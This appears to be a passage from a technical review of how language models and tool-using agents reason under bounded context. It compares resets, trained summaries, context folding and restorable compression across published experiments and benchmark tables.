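The half-filled grid and the list of entries seem unlikely to exceed the size of the state, though Aghajohari and colleagues suggest they can. A 14 × 14 grid has 196 cells, four times as many as a 7 × 7 grid, but even at two tokens per cell it takes only about 400 tokens to write out. The state in the larger set-up was 8K tokens, about 20 times that.

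The state may need to hold more than the grid, though. The Sudoku program works in a fixed order, so its current path implies everything it has ruled out. A model solving a crossword jumps between clues and tries words in no fixed order, so it has to keep a list of the words it has rejected. If a grid has 60 entries and the model has rejected ten words for each, the list takes another 3,000 tokens at five tokens per word. That would leave only about 1,000 tokens of a 4K state for everything else, but it would fit easily into 8K.

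The more likely cause is that a model used to seeing its full history seldom rewrites the grid, so the copied tail may not contain it. The same habit may also explain why Qwen3 needs larger states on mathematics and coding problems. Larger puzzles also tend to take longer, so there are more resets at which a word can drop out. If so, the models lacked training for the task, and the theory does not rule out success at this size.

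To test this, researchers could have the models write out the grid and their rejected guesses before every reset, with the state still limited to 8K tokens. If the loss on large grids disappeared, the copying rule caused it. If the loss persisted, the models must have been using something else from their earlier reasoning.

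## Controlled comparisons with reasoning in one context

Resets lowered accuracy on large crosswords, but in most of the other tests so far they did no harm or even helped. This may be because the carried-over state holds everything the model needs, or because a long context makes the model reason worse, so that almost any shorter text is an improvement. The experiments on Delethink, InftyThink+ and Reasoning Cache can't easily distinguish these explanations, because the runs they compare often differ in training or token limits as well as in what the model reads. In November 2026, Cao and Xie published a cleaner comparison, in which they froze the model that does the reasoning, gave every method the same thinking budget and varied what the model reads after a cut.

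### Truncate, summarize, continue

Their own method uses two models, a solver that reasons and a summarizer that writes the summaries. Only the summarizer gets any training. A run goes as follows:

- The solver reads the question and reasons for up to 4,096 tokens.
- If it hasn't finished, a program cuts the trace and keeps the last 128 tokens word for word.
- The summarizer reads the question and the other 3,968 tokens, and writes a summary of at most 512 tokens in the same first-person style.
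- The program puts the summaries so far and the 128-token tail inside the solver's unfinished reply, so the solver continues from them as if they were its own train of thought.
- The solver writes up to 3,968 more tokens, and the cycle repeats.

Each new summary is added to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. A budget of 32K tokens allows eight summaries, so the state can't exceed 8 × 512 + 128 = 4,224 tokens. With the new reasoning included, the solver's context holds about 8K tokens, similar to Delethink.

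### A reward that needs no answers

The solver still reasons well when its context is short, so training uses its behaviour after the first 4,096 tokens as the standard for a good summary. For each of about 2,500 mathematics questions, the solver writes 4,096 tokens of reasoning and then eight alternative continuations of up to 1,024 tokens each. These continuations stay fixed throughout training. A summary scores well if the solver assigns the continuations nearly the same probability after reading the summary as after reading the full text.

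Let q be the question, a the full 4,096 tokens, s the state (a summary and the tail) and yᵢ token i of a continuation. The change in log-probability is

Δᵢ(s) = log p(yᵢ | q, s, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | q, a, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

A negative value means that the state lacks something that helped to predict the token. With its sign reversed, the plain average of these differences estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In practice this average strongly favours copying the end of the trace, because the next thousand tokens depend mostly on the text just before them. Cao and Xie therefore weight each token by how much worse the solver predicts it from a copy of the last 640 tokens:

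wᵢ = max(0, −Δᵢ(copied tail))

reward = Σ wᵢ × min(Δᵢ(s), 0) / Σ wᵢ

They average the reward over the eight continuations and subtract 1 if the summary reaches its length limit. The minimum prevents a gain on one token from hiding a loss on another.

In an invented example, 98 of the 100 tokens in a continuation follow from the latest few lines, and the other two depend on a coordinate from much earlier. The copied tail loses no log-probability on the 98 tokens but loses 3 units on each of the other two, for an average of −0.06 per token. A summary that includes the coordinate loses 0.1 on each of the 98, because its wording is less exact, and 0.5 on each of the other two. It averages −0.108, which is worse than the copy. With the weights, only the two tokens that depend on the coordinate count, and the summary scores −0.5 against −3 for the copy.

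The signal still covers only the next 1,024 tokens. A fact the solver will need 10,000 tokens later affects the reward only if it already influences what the solver writes next.

### Sixty-four multiplications

In the test with 64 unrelated multiplications, Cao and Xie also gave the solver, R1-Distill 1.5B, other states of at most 256 tokens. Comparing the results across states shows how much of the benefit comes from the cut alone.

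| What the solver keeps after each cut | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything (single context) | 46.9% |
| First 100 and last 156 tokens (Delethink) | 70.7% |
| Untrained summary and last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| Last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| Trained summary and last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| Rule-written note of progress and last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Accuracy is about 41 points higher with the rule-written note than with a single context. Copying the last 256 tokens, with no selection, gives 27 of those points. In this comparison, about two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from avoiding the harm of a long context, and the rest comes from the quality of the state.

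The trained summaries help mainly by recording the solver's place in the list. In one run, the first cut fell in the middle of Problem 13, which was 667 × 34. The untrained summary contained only the current product. The solver completed it, took it for the whole task and stopped, so it never attempted the remaining 51 problems. The trained summary also recorded that Problems 1 to 12 were done, and the solver got 63 of the 64 right. 90% of the trained summaries recorded which problems were done, compared with 52% of the untrained ones.

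Starting again, as Reasoning Cache does, was much less effective than using trained summaries. A restart can't help much if a single attempt is already too long for the model. Cao and Xie gave Reasoning Cache 128K tokens, more than twice the budget of the other methods, and a cache, written by rules, that listed every answer so far. On Problems 57 to 63, its accuracy rose from 4% after the first attempt to 28% after the eighth, while the trained summaries reached 80% in one run. In their printed example, the solver had a full list of answers but did not use it. It started again at Problem 1 and broke down in the same part of the problem list.

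### Mathematics and puzzles at 32K tokens

Independent multiplications are an extreme case, so Cao and Xie ran the same comparison on competition mathematics and three kinds of puzzle. Zebra puzzles are the same type as Einstein's puzzle. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto goals in a small grid. In Futoshiki, the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy a set of inequality signs.

The table shows accuracy in percent over 32 runs per problem, with a budget of 32K solver tokens. In this comparison, Delethink and Reasoning Cache run without the reinforcement learning that their inventors added.

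| Solver and test | Single context | Untrained summary | Reasoning Cache | Delethink | Trained summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024–2026 | 24.0 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 28.5 |
| 1.5B, BeyondAIME | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| 1.5B, HMMT Feb. 2025 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| 4B, AIME 2024–2026 | 53.4 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 61.1 |
| 4B, BeyondAIME | 31.8 | 35.2 | 36.8 | 34.9 | 36.6 |
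| 4B, HMMT Feb. 2025 | 29.9 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| 4B, Zebra | 48.1 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| 4B, Sokoban | 37.5 | 34.0 | 39.9 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| 4B, Futoshiki | 45.2 | 34.2 | 42.4 | 45.9 | 46.1 |

The trained summaries scored higher than the single context in all nine rows, but the leads of 0.6 points on HMMT with the smaller solver and 0.9 points on Futoshiki are no larger than their standard errors. The 7.7-point lead on AIME with the 4B solver has a standard error of 1.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

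On mathematics, the choice of carried-over state matters little. Over all 220 problems, the 4B solver scored 40.4% in a single context, 44.6% with Delethink, 45.0% with untrained summaries, 45.9% with Reasoning Cache and 46.5% with trained summaries. The four carried-over states differ greatly in length and content, but their scores are within two points of each other, and untrained summaries give three-quarters of the gain that trained summaries do. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from shortening the context.

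The traces support this. In a single context, the solver tends to answer early, and some runs that continue get stuck repeating the same text. When the reasoning is cut into segments, the 4B solver hardly ever gets stuck on mathematics, even if the only text carried over is a copy of the end of the previous segment. On the puzzles, the single-context solver often writes that it is giving up and then starts repeating itself.

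The solver does use its earlier reasoning, however, and a state that loses too much of it cancels the benefit of the shorter context. As a control, Cao and Xie trained a summarizer only to stay within its length limit. Its summaries had a median length of 139 tokens. With them, the 4B solver scored 48.1% on AIME, compared with 53.4% in a single context and 59.3% with a summarizer of the same size trained on the full reward.

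### When the state loses or invents something

Untrained summaries also lowered accuracy on two of the puzzles, by 3.5 points on Sokoban and 11 on Futoshiki. In the printed Sokoban example, the untrained summary replays recent moves until it reaches the length limit and omits the goal locations. On Futoshiki, two-thirds of the untrained summaries hit the limit. The untrained summaries kept 33% of the numbers and cell assignments that a program could extract from the solver's reasoning, while trained summaries kept 57%.

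A summary can also add things. With the 4B solver on mathematics, 30% of the items in untrained summaries were missing from the source or conflicted with it. Training reduced this to 7%. In an HMMT problem, the smaller solver had to find the area of the quadrilateral formed by the circumcentres of four triangles. At the first cut it had found three centres:

- ABC: (11/2, 47√15/10)
- BCD: (17/2, 33√15/10)
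- CDA: (17/2, 11√15/10)

The untrained summary stated that DAB had the same centre as CDA, though the solver had never derived this. The solver continued from there and gave a wrong answer after 22,410 tokens. The trained summary recorded that DAB was unfinished. The solver then found DAB's centre at (11/2, 9√15/10), which makes the figure a trapezoid with parallel sides of 3.8√15 and 2.2√15, three units apart. It gave the correct area, 9√15, after 8,064 tokens.

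Delethink carries over a copied tail of the reasoning, so this step can't add invented content, but on Sokoban it still scored 1.8 points below the single context. The board stays in view as part of the question, but the solver's coordinate system and list of goal positions carry over only if they are in the tail, and in the traces that Cao and Xie inspected, they often weren't. The 4K-token tail had room for them, since the trained summary in the printed example fits the coordinates, goals, boxes, plan and player's position into 387 tokens. The loss seems to come from failing to select the right information, and training with resets might reduce it by teaching the solver to restate what it needs.

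### Longer budgets and a stopping rule

With 128K tokens, the trained summaries' lead over a single context grew in most tests. How much it grew depends on how one scores runs that use up their tokens without answering. Cao and Xie mainly count these as wrong at 128K, but at 32K they made the solver answer. The table shows the lead in percentage points.

| Test | 32K, forced answers | 128K, forced answers | 128K, no answer counts as wrong |
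|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics, 4B | 6.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Zebra | 6.6 | 11.0 | 17.2 |
| Sokoban | 4.1 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Futoshiki | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With the same scoring at both lengths, the lead grows on four of the five tests and stays about the same on Sokoban. The summarizer was trained only on 4K-token traces, so its summaries evidently stay usable over many more handovers than it was trained on.

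On mathematics with the 4B solver, trained summaries no longer outperform untrained ones at 128K. Cao and Xie suggest that the extra tokens let the solver rederive what a poor summary left out. Even at 128K, untrained summaries still score about one point below the single context on Sokoban and about seven points below it on Futoshiki. For these two puzzles, the program keeps every summary, so the state grows with the trace and could hold about 16K tokens after 32 cuts. These results therefore don't show that a small, fixed state is enough. For mathematics and Zebra, the program keeps only the first summary and the latest seven.

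With the 4B solver at 128K, Reasoning Cache beats the trained summaries by 4.2 points on mathematics and 2.6 points on Zebra. But it is the only method that continues after the solver has given an answer. On mathematics, it scores 52.2% with all eight attempts, but 42.9% if it stops at the first attempt that ends by itself, which is about five points below the trained summaries. On Futoshiki, stopping at the first complete answer would raise its score from about 41% to 49.9%, compared with 47.2% for the trained summaries. The ranking therefore depends on when each method stops as well as on the state it carries, and Cao and Xie did not test their summaries with repeated attempts.

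### The problem of the baseline

Reasoning in a single context is a weak baseline if that context makes the model worse, because cutting text can then raise accuracy even when some of that text was useful. To show that the discarded text was unnecessary, a bounded method has to match the accuracy of a model that can handle the full history.

Cao and Xie chose their two solver models because both have a short effective context, which left room for improvement. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models loop on AIME problems, counting a response as looping if it repeated the same passage at least 20 times. At low temperature, which makes token choice less random, R1-Distill 1.5B looped in 76% of its responses and the 32B model from the same family in 37%. Small models trained on a larger model's traces looped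 much more than the larger model, which Pipis and colleagues attribute to imperfect learning. Cao and Xie used a higher temperature, at which loops are rarer, but one of their solvers is more prone to looping than the larger models in its family.

The comparison using the 4B solver has a different weakness. All methods had the same token limit, but they did different amounts of reasoning. On the 220 mathematics problems, 91% of the solver's first attempts in the Reasoning Cache runs ended on their own within 16K tokens. Its single-context runs therefore seldom used even half of a 32K budget, while runs with cuts went on for longer. As with Delethink's "infinite budget illusion", part of the gain may come from reasoning for longer. The gain was largest on problems of intermediate difficulty. On the hardest problems, accuracy stayed low even when the solver took much longer to answer.

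### Do stronger models degrade as well?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether larger models lose as much accuracy in long contexts as smaller ones. If they did, the baseline problem would matter less in practice, because every real system would benefit from resets.

Length alone doesn't seem to make most models fail. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on logical chains of increasing length. Most had perfect or near-perfect accuracy up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, an 8B model distilled from R1 fell to 70% and a 14B version of R1 to 85%, but the five instruction-tuned models made no mistakes. However, such chains are probably much shorter than an olympiad trace. Models struggle sooner on planning problems. In *SokoBench*, Monti et al. (2026) found that reasoning models consistently got worse on simplified Sokoban puzzles once the solution needed more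 than 25 moves.

Newer commercial models are also less accurate when they reason for longer. In *AbductionBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 78.5% on short inputs with two-step chains and 53.1% with eight-step chains. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy in earlier studies first rose with length and then fell. But *AbductionBench* cautions about its own result that models write more when a problem is hard, so long chains would go with wrong answers even if length did no harm.

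In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) avoided this difficulty by giving models the same problems with and without irrelevant text in front of them. The table shows percent accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench.

| Model | Problem alone | After a long extract from Shakespeare | After another problem in the same chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
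| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 |

All five models did worse with the extra text, with losses ranging from under half a point to nearly ten points. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, lost the least. The text used in the last column is closer to a model's own reasoning than Shakespeare is, and the losses with it are smaller for every model except Qwen3.5-27B.

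The models also reasoned for less time, mostly because they checked less after reaching a first answer. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by removing the last 64 tokens from finished traces of Qwen3-32B and letting the model write them again. It ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text, and in 46% with 16K tokens of irrelevant text in front of the same trace. A similar effect may explain why Cao and Xie's single-context runs stop so early. But shorter reasoning doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7B model to keep reasoning at nearly its usual length after 32K tokens of unrelated chat, and it still scored 89.8% on MATH500, compared with 96.1% without the chat.

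In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-235B on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The model got none of the questions right when its reasoning trace exceeded 80K tokens. With a small add-on that deletes useless passages every 5,000 tokens, accuracy on those questions rose to about 50% according to the abstract, though the conclusion gives 28%.

This does not show that length caused the failures, because Zheng and colleagues selected the questions by the length of the original model's traces, and a model that is stuck writes long traces. The original model would probably also solve some of these questions on a second run, since they were chosen because its first run went badly. They warn that the sample is small, and each question had only one run.

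### Comparisons on larger models

Their averages over six benchmarks are more reliable. Deleting passages raised accuracy by 3.9 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.8 for Qwen3-30B and 1.3 for Qwen3-235B. The add-on trained for the 8B model also raised the accuracy of the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale on IMO-AnswerBench from 83.5% to 85.9% and cut its tokens by 46%. So large models can do without much of their earlier text, but the gain at 235B is small and depends partly on careful selection, since the average fell by 1.7 points when Qwen3-235B picked the passages itself without training. The method is also less drastic than a reset, because it keeps the exact wording of everything it doesn't delete.

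*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning with summaries to reasoning in a single context, in web search and mathematics. The search agents had up to 309 billion parameters, and the largest mathematics model was Qwen3-30B. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, summaries raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points, but agents without them had to stop when their context was full. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-30B averaged 50.6% in one context and 54.9% with a summary every 16K tokens. However, the single-context runs stopped at 16K tokens, while the runs with summaries used 26K on average, so the higher accuracy may come from the extra reasoning.

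Their comparison of two summary schedules is fairer, because both used nearly the same number of tokens. When the model summarized only after checking that it had just finished a sub-problem, the average rose to 56.4%. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 41.5% to 45.1%. Summarizing in the middle of a derivation evidently loses something. Li and colleagues also tracked the smaller model's answers from one summary to the next on IMO-AnswerBench. The answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so a modest net gain can include many losses.

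*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest loss against a strong baseline. The researchers trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, or memento, after each one. In the training data, an average block has about 1,150 tokens and its memento 194. Once the model has written a memento, a program removes the block it summarizes from the KV cache. Qwen3-32B handled ordinary long reasoning well, scoring 75.2% on AIME 2026. With mementos it scored 72.6%. Averaged over five groups of benchmarks, the loss was 3.5 points at 32B and 6.3 at 8B.

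Some of this may come from the fine-tuning, which used another model's traces, and Kontonis and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can close the remaining gap. But their method, like other ways of deleting cache entries, can preserve more information than a true reset, because the remaining keys and values can hold information from the erased text. When they recomputed these keys and values from the mementos alone, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 15 points.

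That result is good evidence that the erased text still mattered to these models. It probably overstates how much information a written summary must lose, because the models had learned to rely on the hidden trace, and a model trained without it might write fuller mementos. Still, a milder method loses a few points against a baseline that can handle long reasoning, while stricter methods gain several against baselines that can't. The strength of the baselines would explain this better than differences in the quality of the states.

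A more direct test replaces a model's history in the middle of a task and leaves everything else unchanged. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026) did this with six set-ups of open-weight models, including GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M3, on multi-stage tasks with tools. One copy of the model continued from its original reasoning and succeeded in 165 of 174 runs. Another continued from a compact rewrite, succeeded in 166, and usually reasoned for less time afterwards. This is close to what short-step decomposition would predict, but the original runs already succeeded 95% of the time, and Hristov included only rewrites that had passed a check for fidelity. Rewording can also reduce success, as paraphrases of about the same length as the original lowered it from 68 to 59 out of 69.

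Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, analysed similar paired replays without such a filter. An agent based on the MiniMax M3 model continued from each of 590 points, both with its previous context and with a summary. At 344 of these points, the agent made more calls that failed or repeated earlier ones in its next three actions when it had the summary. The average increase over all 590 points was 0.35 calls. The window was deliberately small, at 4,096 tokens. Each comparison rests on three to five replays per version, so some of the 344 increases are noise.

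Stronger summarizers add unsupported content too. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote during agent tasks. Of the entries under decisions and things to do, 38.7% had no support in either the tool outputs or the previous summary. Some of these may be sound inferences, but the agent reads them in the same list as established facts.

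## Folding memory in agents that use tools

An agent is a model that works by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading what they return. Most of its context is therefore text it didn't write. *ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool outputs took up about 59% of the context at its longest across 50 software tasks. An agent can't derive the contents of a lost web page the way a model can derive a lost step of algebra from the question, but it can often open the page again.

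Some of an agent's progress also exists outside its context. If it edits a file, the file stays edited after a reset. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. One successful run of each was stopped partway through, and a language model shortened its history to about a tenth of its length. The agent continued from this summary, with only as many further actions as the original run had needed. On average it finished 56.7% of the tasks.

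The average combines two opposite trends. The table shows the percentage of tasks finished, separately for web searches and for coding tasks, which involve fixing real bugs in public software projects. In the last two columns, the agent had neither its history nor a summary.

| Run stopped after | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, edited files only | Coding, original files only |
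|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

Later interruptions do more harm in search, where the evidence so far exists only in the context, and less harm in coding, because the files already contain most of the solution. A coding agent that succeeds with a short context may therefore still depend on a large state, most of it on disk.

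The limit on actions probably makes the losses look larger than they are. A continuation fails if it takes a longer route than the original run, which could happen even with the full history.

### Branches that fold away

In October 2025, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave an agent two extra commands for managing its own context:

- "Branch" starts a subtask, with a detailed instruction that the agent writes for itself. The agent can still see the main thread while it works on the subtask, so a branch is not a context-free step.
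- "Return" ends the subtask with a short message about the outcome. A program then removes everything the agent read and wrote in the branch and adds the message to the main thread.

The agent works on one branch at a time, and a branch can't open further branches. In one search for a research publication, four branches reduced a history of 107K tokens to 6K.

A reward for correct final results wasn't enough to teach this. Agents ran long searches in the main thread, or finished a subtask and then carried on with the rest of the work in the same branch. Sun and colleagues therefore added three penalties, which apply to individual tokens:

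- −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half of the context limit, except in turns that open a branch;
- −0.2 for every token in a branch if another model, GPT-5-nano, judges that the agent went beyond the subtask;
- −1 for tokens in a turn with a failed tool call.

If R is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and Q is the penalty on a token, the token's advantage is

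A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

where "clip" keeps the sum between 0 and 1. Suppose four of the eight runs on a task succeed, so that the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. An ordinary token in a successful run then has an advantage of +1. A token in a branch that strayed has +0.6, and one in an overfull main thread has −1, as if the run had failed. In a failed run, R + Q can't rise above 0, so the penalties change nothing. The agent learns to manage its context only from runs that succeed.

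The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B before and after reinforcement learning. The search test has 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, and the coding test is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 bugs to fix.

| Agent | Context limit | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 32K | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
| Full history | 327K | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
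| Summary whenever the context is full | 32K, up to 10 times | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
| Folding, ordinary training | 32K, up to 10 branches | 42.0 → 56.7 | 49.2 → 56.4 |
| Folding, training with penalties | 32K, up to 10 branches | 42.0 → 62.0 | 49.2 → 58.0 |

Before training, folding was about six points less accurate than keeping the full history with a 327K limit. After ordinary training the two were roughly level, with folding ahead on search and slightly behind on coding. Folding clearly leads only on search, and only with the penalties. That lead is eight points, or 12 questions out of 150, and sampling error alone is about four points for each score.

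The trained folding agent also made more tool calls, with 19 per search question and 97 per bug, compared with 10 and 55 for the agent with the 327K context. As with Delethink, some of the gain may come from working longer on each task.

With the same ordinary training, folding beat summaries by four points on search and by one on coding. A likely reason is that a branch ends when its subtask does, whereas a full context can force a summary partway through one. Models also did better on mathematics when they summarized after finishing a sub-problem.

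Two further tests help show how far these tasks can be divided. Sun and colleagues joined up to 50 easy questions into one long task, and folding's advantage grew with the number of questions. The agent opened an average of 33 branches for 50 questions, although it had never had more than ten in training. But the questions were unrelated, so the work was already divided in the prompt. Sun and colleagues also trained an agent to run several branches in parallel, which is closer to Ought's picture of many assistants. It read 110 pages per question instead of 80 and scored 61.3%, no better than with one branch at a time. They suggest that these searches go deep rather than wide, with each step depending on what the last one found.

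### Folding into structured memories

In Context-Folding the main thread survives and only the branches disappear. DeepAgent, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepAgent*, also published in October 2025, replaces the entire history. The agent can give a fold command at any point, for instance when it has finished a subtask or realized that an approach is wrong. A second model then reads the history and writes three records:

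- an episodic memory, which logs the main events, decisions and completed subtasks;
- a working memory, with the current goal, recent obstacles and next steps;
- a tool memory, which lists the tools the agent has used, how it called them and how well they worked.

The records have fixed, named fields instead of free prose. Li and colleagues expect this to protect details that a long summary might drop. For example, obstacles have their own field, so the second model is less likely to leave out a failed attempt.

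Training rewards the final result, correct tool calls and efficient folding. The score for folding compares the length of a run that folds with the length of one that doesn't:

S = (L_direct − L_fold) / (L_direct + L_fold)

If a run takes 30,000 tokens without folding and 20,000 with it, S is 10,000/50,000, or 0.2. This score favours short runs, whatever the memories contain. Only the reward for the final result encourages the agent to fold where the memories will be useful.

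With QwQ-32B as the main model, the trained agent scored 53.3% with folding and 44.7% without it on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. On three other benchmarks the difference was between one and four points. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the chance to "take a breath" and plan again. The gain could also come from folding making room for more work, and comparing results with and without folding can't separate the two explanations.

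### A summary changes what the agent reads next

When an agent writes its own summaries, every update to its weights during training also changes what it will read later. A search engine, by contrast, returns the same results for the same query however the weights change. In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that standard reinforcement learning assumes that updates don't change what the agent will read. They describe a feedback loop in which a poor summary leaves out something vital, the run fails, and the resulting update makes later summaries worse.

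Summaries also get little of the training signal. If they make up 10% of the tokens in a run, they have about 10% of the influence on each update, even though the rest of the run depends on them. Shao and colleagues propose three changes:

- They compute the training loss for summary tokens separately from the loss for all other tokens. A summary earns +0.2 if the agent used it in a successful run and −0.2 if the agent wrote it when there was nothing to summarize.
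- They add a penalty for any difference between the agent's token probabilities when it reads the summary and when it reads the full history.
- They train on only a sample of the turns in each run, because every turn after a summary has a different context that the model must process afresh. They report that training is about five times faster as a result.

The penalty is close to Cao and Xie's criterion for a good summary, but here it trains the agent that both writes and reads the summary. The evidence for it is mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the share of exact answers from 26.7% to 29.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions each need several documents. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it made no real difference (29.2% without it and 29.0% with it). The penalty also trains the agent to match its behaviour with the full history, which is a doubtful standard if a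 long history makes the agent worse. InftyThink+ and Context-Folding both improved steadily without these changes, so this kind of training risks the vicious circle but does not always cause it.

### Folding that the agent can undo

Every method so far discards text for good. Su and colleagues measured the loss by running several common ways of shortening an agent's context on the same 50 software tasks. They counted a lost token as recoverable if the method could bring it back or the agent could reread an unchanged file. With four of the methods, between 17% and 48% of all tool output was unrecoverable.

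The paper's own method, ReFold, keeps the whole history outside the context and changes only what the agent sees. At each step, the agent writes one line about what it is doing and lists any recent steps whose output it no longer needs. A program replaces those steps with their one-line descriptions, plus a few details such as function names or search hits. It also replaces repeated output with a pointer to the earlier copy. If the agent later needs a step that was replaced, such as step 12, it types "restore 12", and the program appends the original output to the context.

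The program rewrites old text only once every three steps, because each change forces the model to recompute the keys and values for the changed text and everything after it. When Su and colleagues hid old outputs at every step instead, the share of the context the model could reuse fell from 84% to 23%.

Across five benchmarks and two Qwen3.6 models, ReFold used up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than the full history and solved as many tasks. This suggests that agents seldom need most of their old tool output in view. It is weaker evidence that they can work from a small state, because they can still retrieve the whole history with one command. ReFold also puts no fixed limit on the context. In the paper's comparison, only summaries kept every run within a 16K budget. Methods that shortened only tool output let the agent's own commands and reasoning accumulate.

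### What dropped text costs

An agent that loses information to compression may still finish its task by fetching the information again, so counting finished tasks can miss the harm. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, measured the extra work in a small planning game. The agent has to complete ten jobs in 24 turns. Some jobs must wait for others or for a shared resource, and the agent discovers some of these rules only when an attempt fails. Three of the agent's tools look up information, and the fourth carries out a job.

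With the full history, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 80% of the jobs and made 19 look-ups per game. Liu then cut the context to a fifth, either summarizing the older turns or dropping them. With the summary, the agent completed 83% of the jobs and made 19.5 look-ups per game. Without it, the agent completed 72% and made 55. The rise in look-ups is statistically significant, but the fall in completed jobs is not. At a tenth of the context, without a summary, the fall in completed jobs was also significant.

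The summary in this experiment is better than a real agent could count on. A program compiled it by copying the facts the agent had observed, so it couldn't contain misread or invented facts. The result shows that the agent can do without the wording of its history and without its earlier reasoning, as long as it still has the facts.

Liu restored two sets of missing facts to check that their absence had caused the extra look-ups. The first described how the jobs depend on each other and which resources are in use, which the agent could look up again. The second contained what the agent had learned only from failed attempts.

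| Context | Jobs completed | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 86% | 38.8 |
| Cut to a fifth, older turns dropped | 66% | 72.9 |
| Same, with the facts it could look up restored | 80% | 35.8 |
| Same, with the lessons of failed attempts restored | 78% | 69.0 |

Each set recovered more than half of the lost completion, but only the facts that the agent could look up stopped the extra calls. An agent can't look up the lessons of its failures, so losing them doesn't increase the number of look-ups. These figures come from a separate group of games, so the scores for the full and shortened histories each differ from the earlier ones by six points.

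The effect of a shorter context also varies with the model and the task. With a fifth of the context, GPT-5.5 made 64 look-ups instead of 21 and completed the same number of jobs. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, dropping old turns caused no extra looking around, because the agent could see what it needed from where it stood. That is a weak test, though, since the agent completed only about 10% of the chores even with its full history.

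### Where less history is better

An agent can also do better with a summary than with its full history. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 enter 50 hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software, line by line, until each bill was fully allocated. It completed 71.0% of the bills with the full history, 79.0% with only the last five tool results, and 91.6% with those results plus a short summary of earlier steps. The version with the summary used little more than a third of the tokens that the full history did.

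This task suits a short context unusually well. Every tool result contains a new copy of the form, so only the latest one is current. The bill stays in the context as part of the question. The summary mainly adds a record of what the agent has already entered, which matters when a bill lists two hotel taxes of different amounts.

In other cases an agent with its full history fails because it never writes down an intermediate result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Parsing the Stream*, had an agent open 120 files in turn and report the sum of the numbers in them. Each file contained one number and the name of the next file. The agent succeeded in 8 of 30 runs with its full history. It succeeded in all 30 when a program kept a running total and showed it alongside the last five steps. It also succeeded in all 30 with the full history when it was told to write a short note of its progress at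 every step. So the agent could handle the long context as long as it kept its partial result up to date.

In an earlier version of this test, ordinary model-written summaries led to success in only 3 of 10 runs. The program's running total worked only because its designers knew that the answer was a sum. When the signs alternated, so that the order of the files mattered, the agent with the running total failed all 10 runs at 120 files. The agent succeeded in 9 of 10 runs when it used its own notes.

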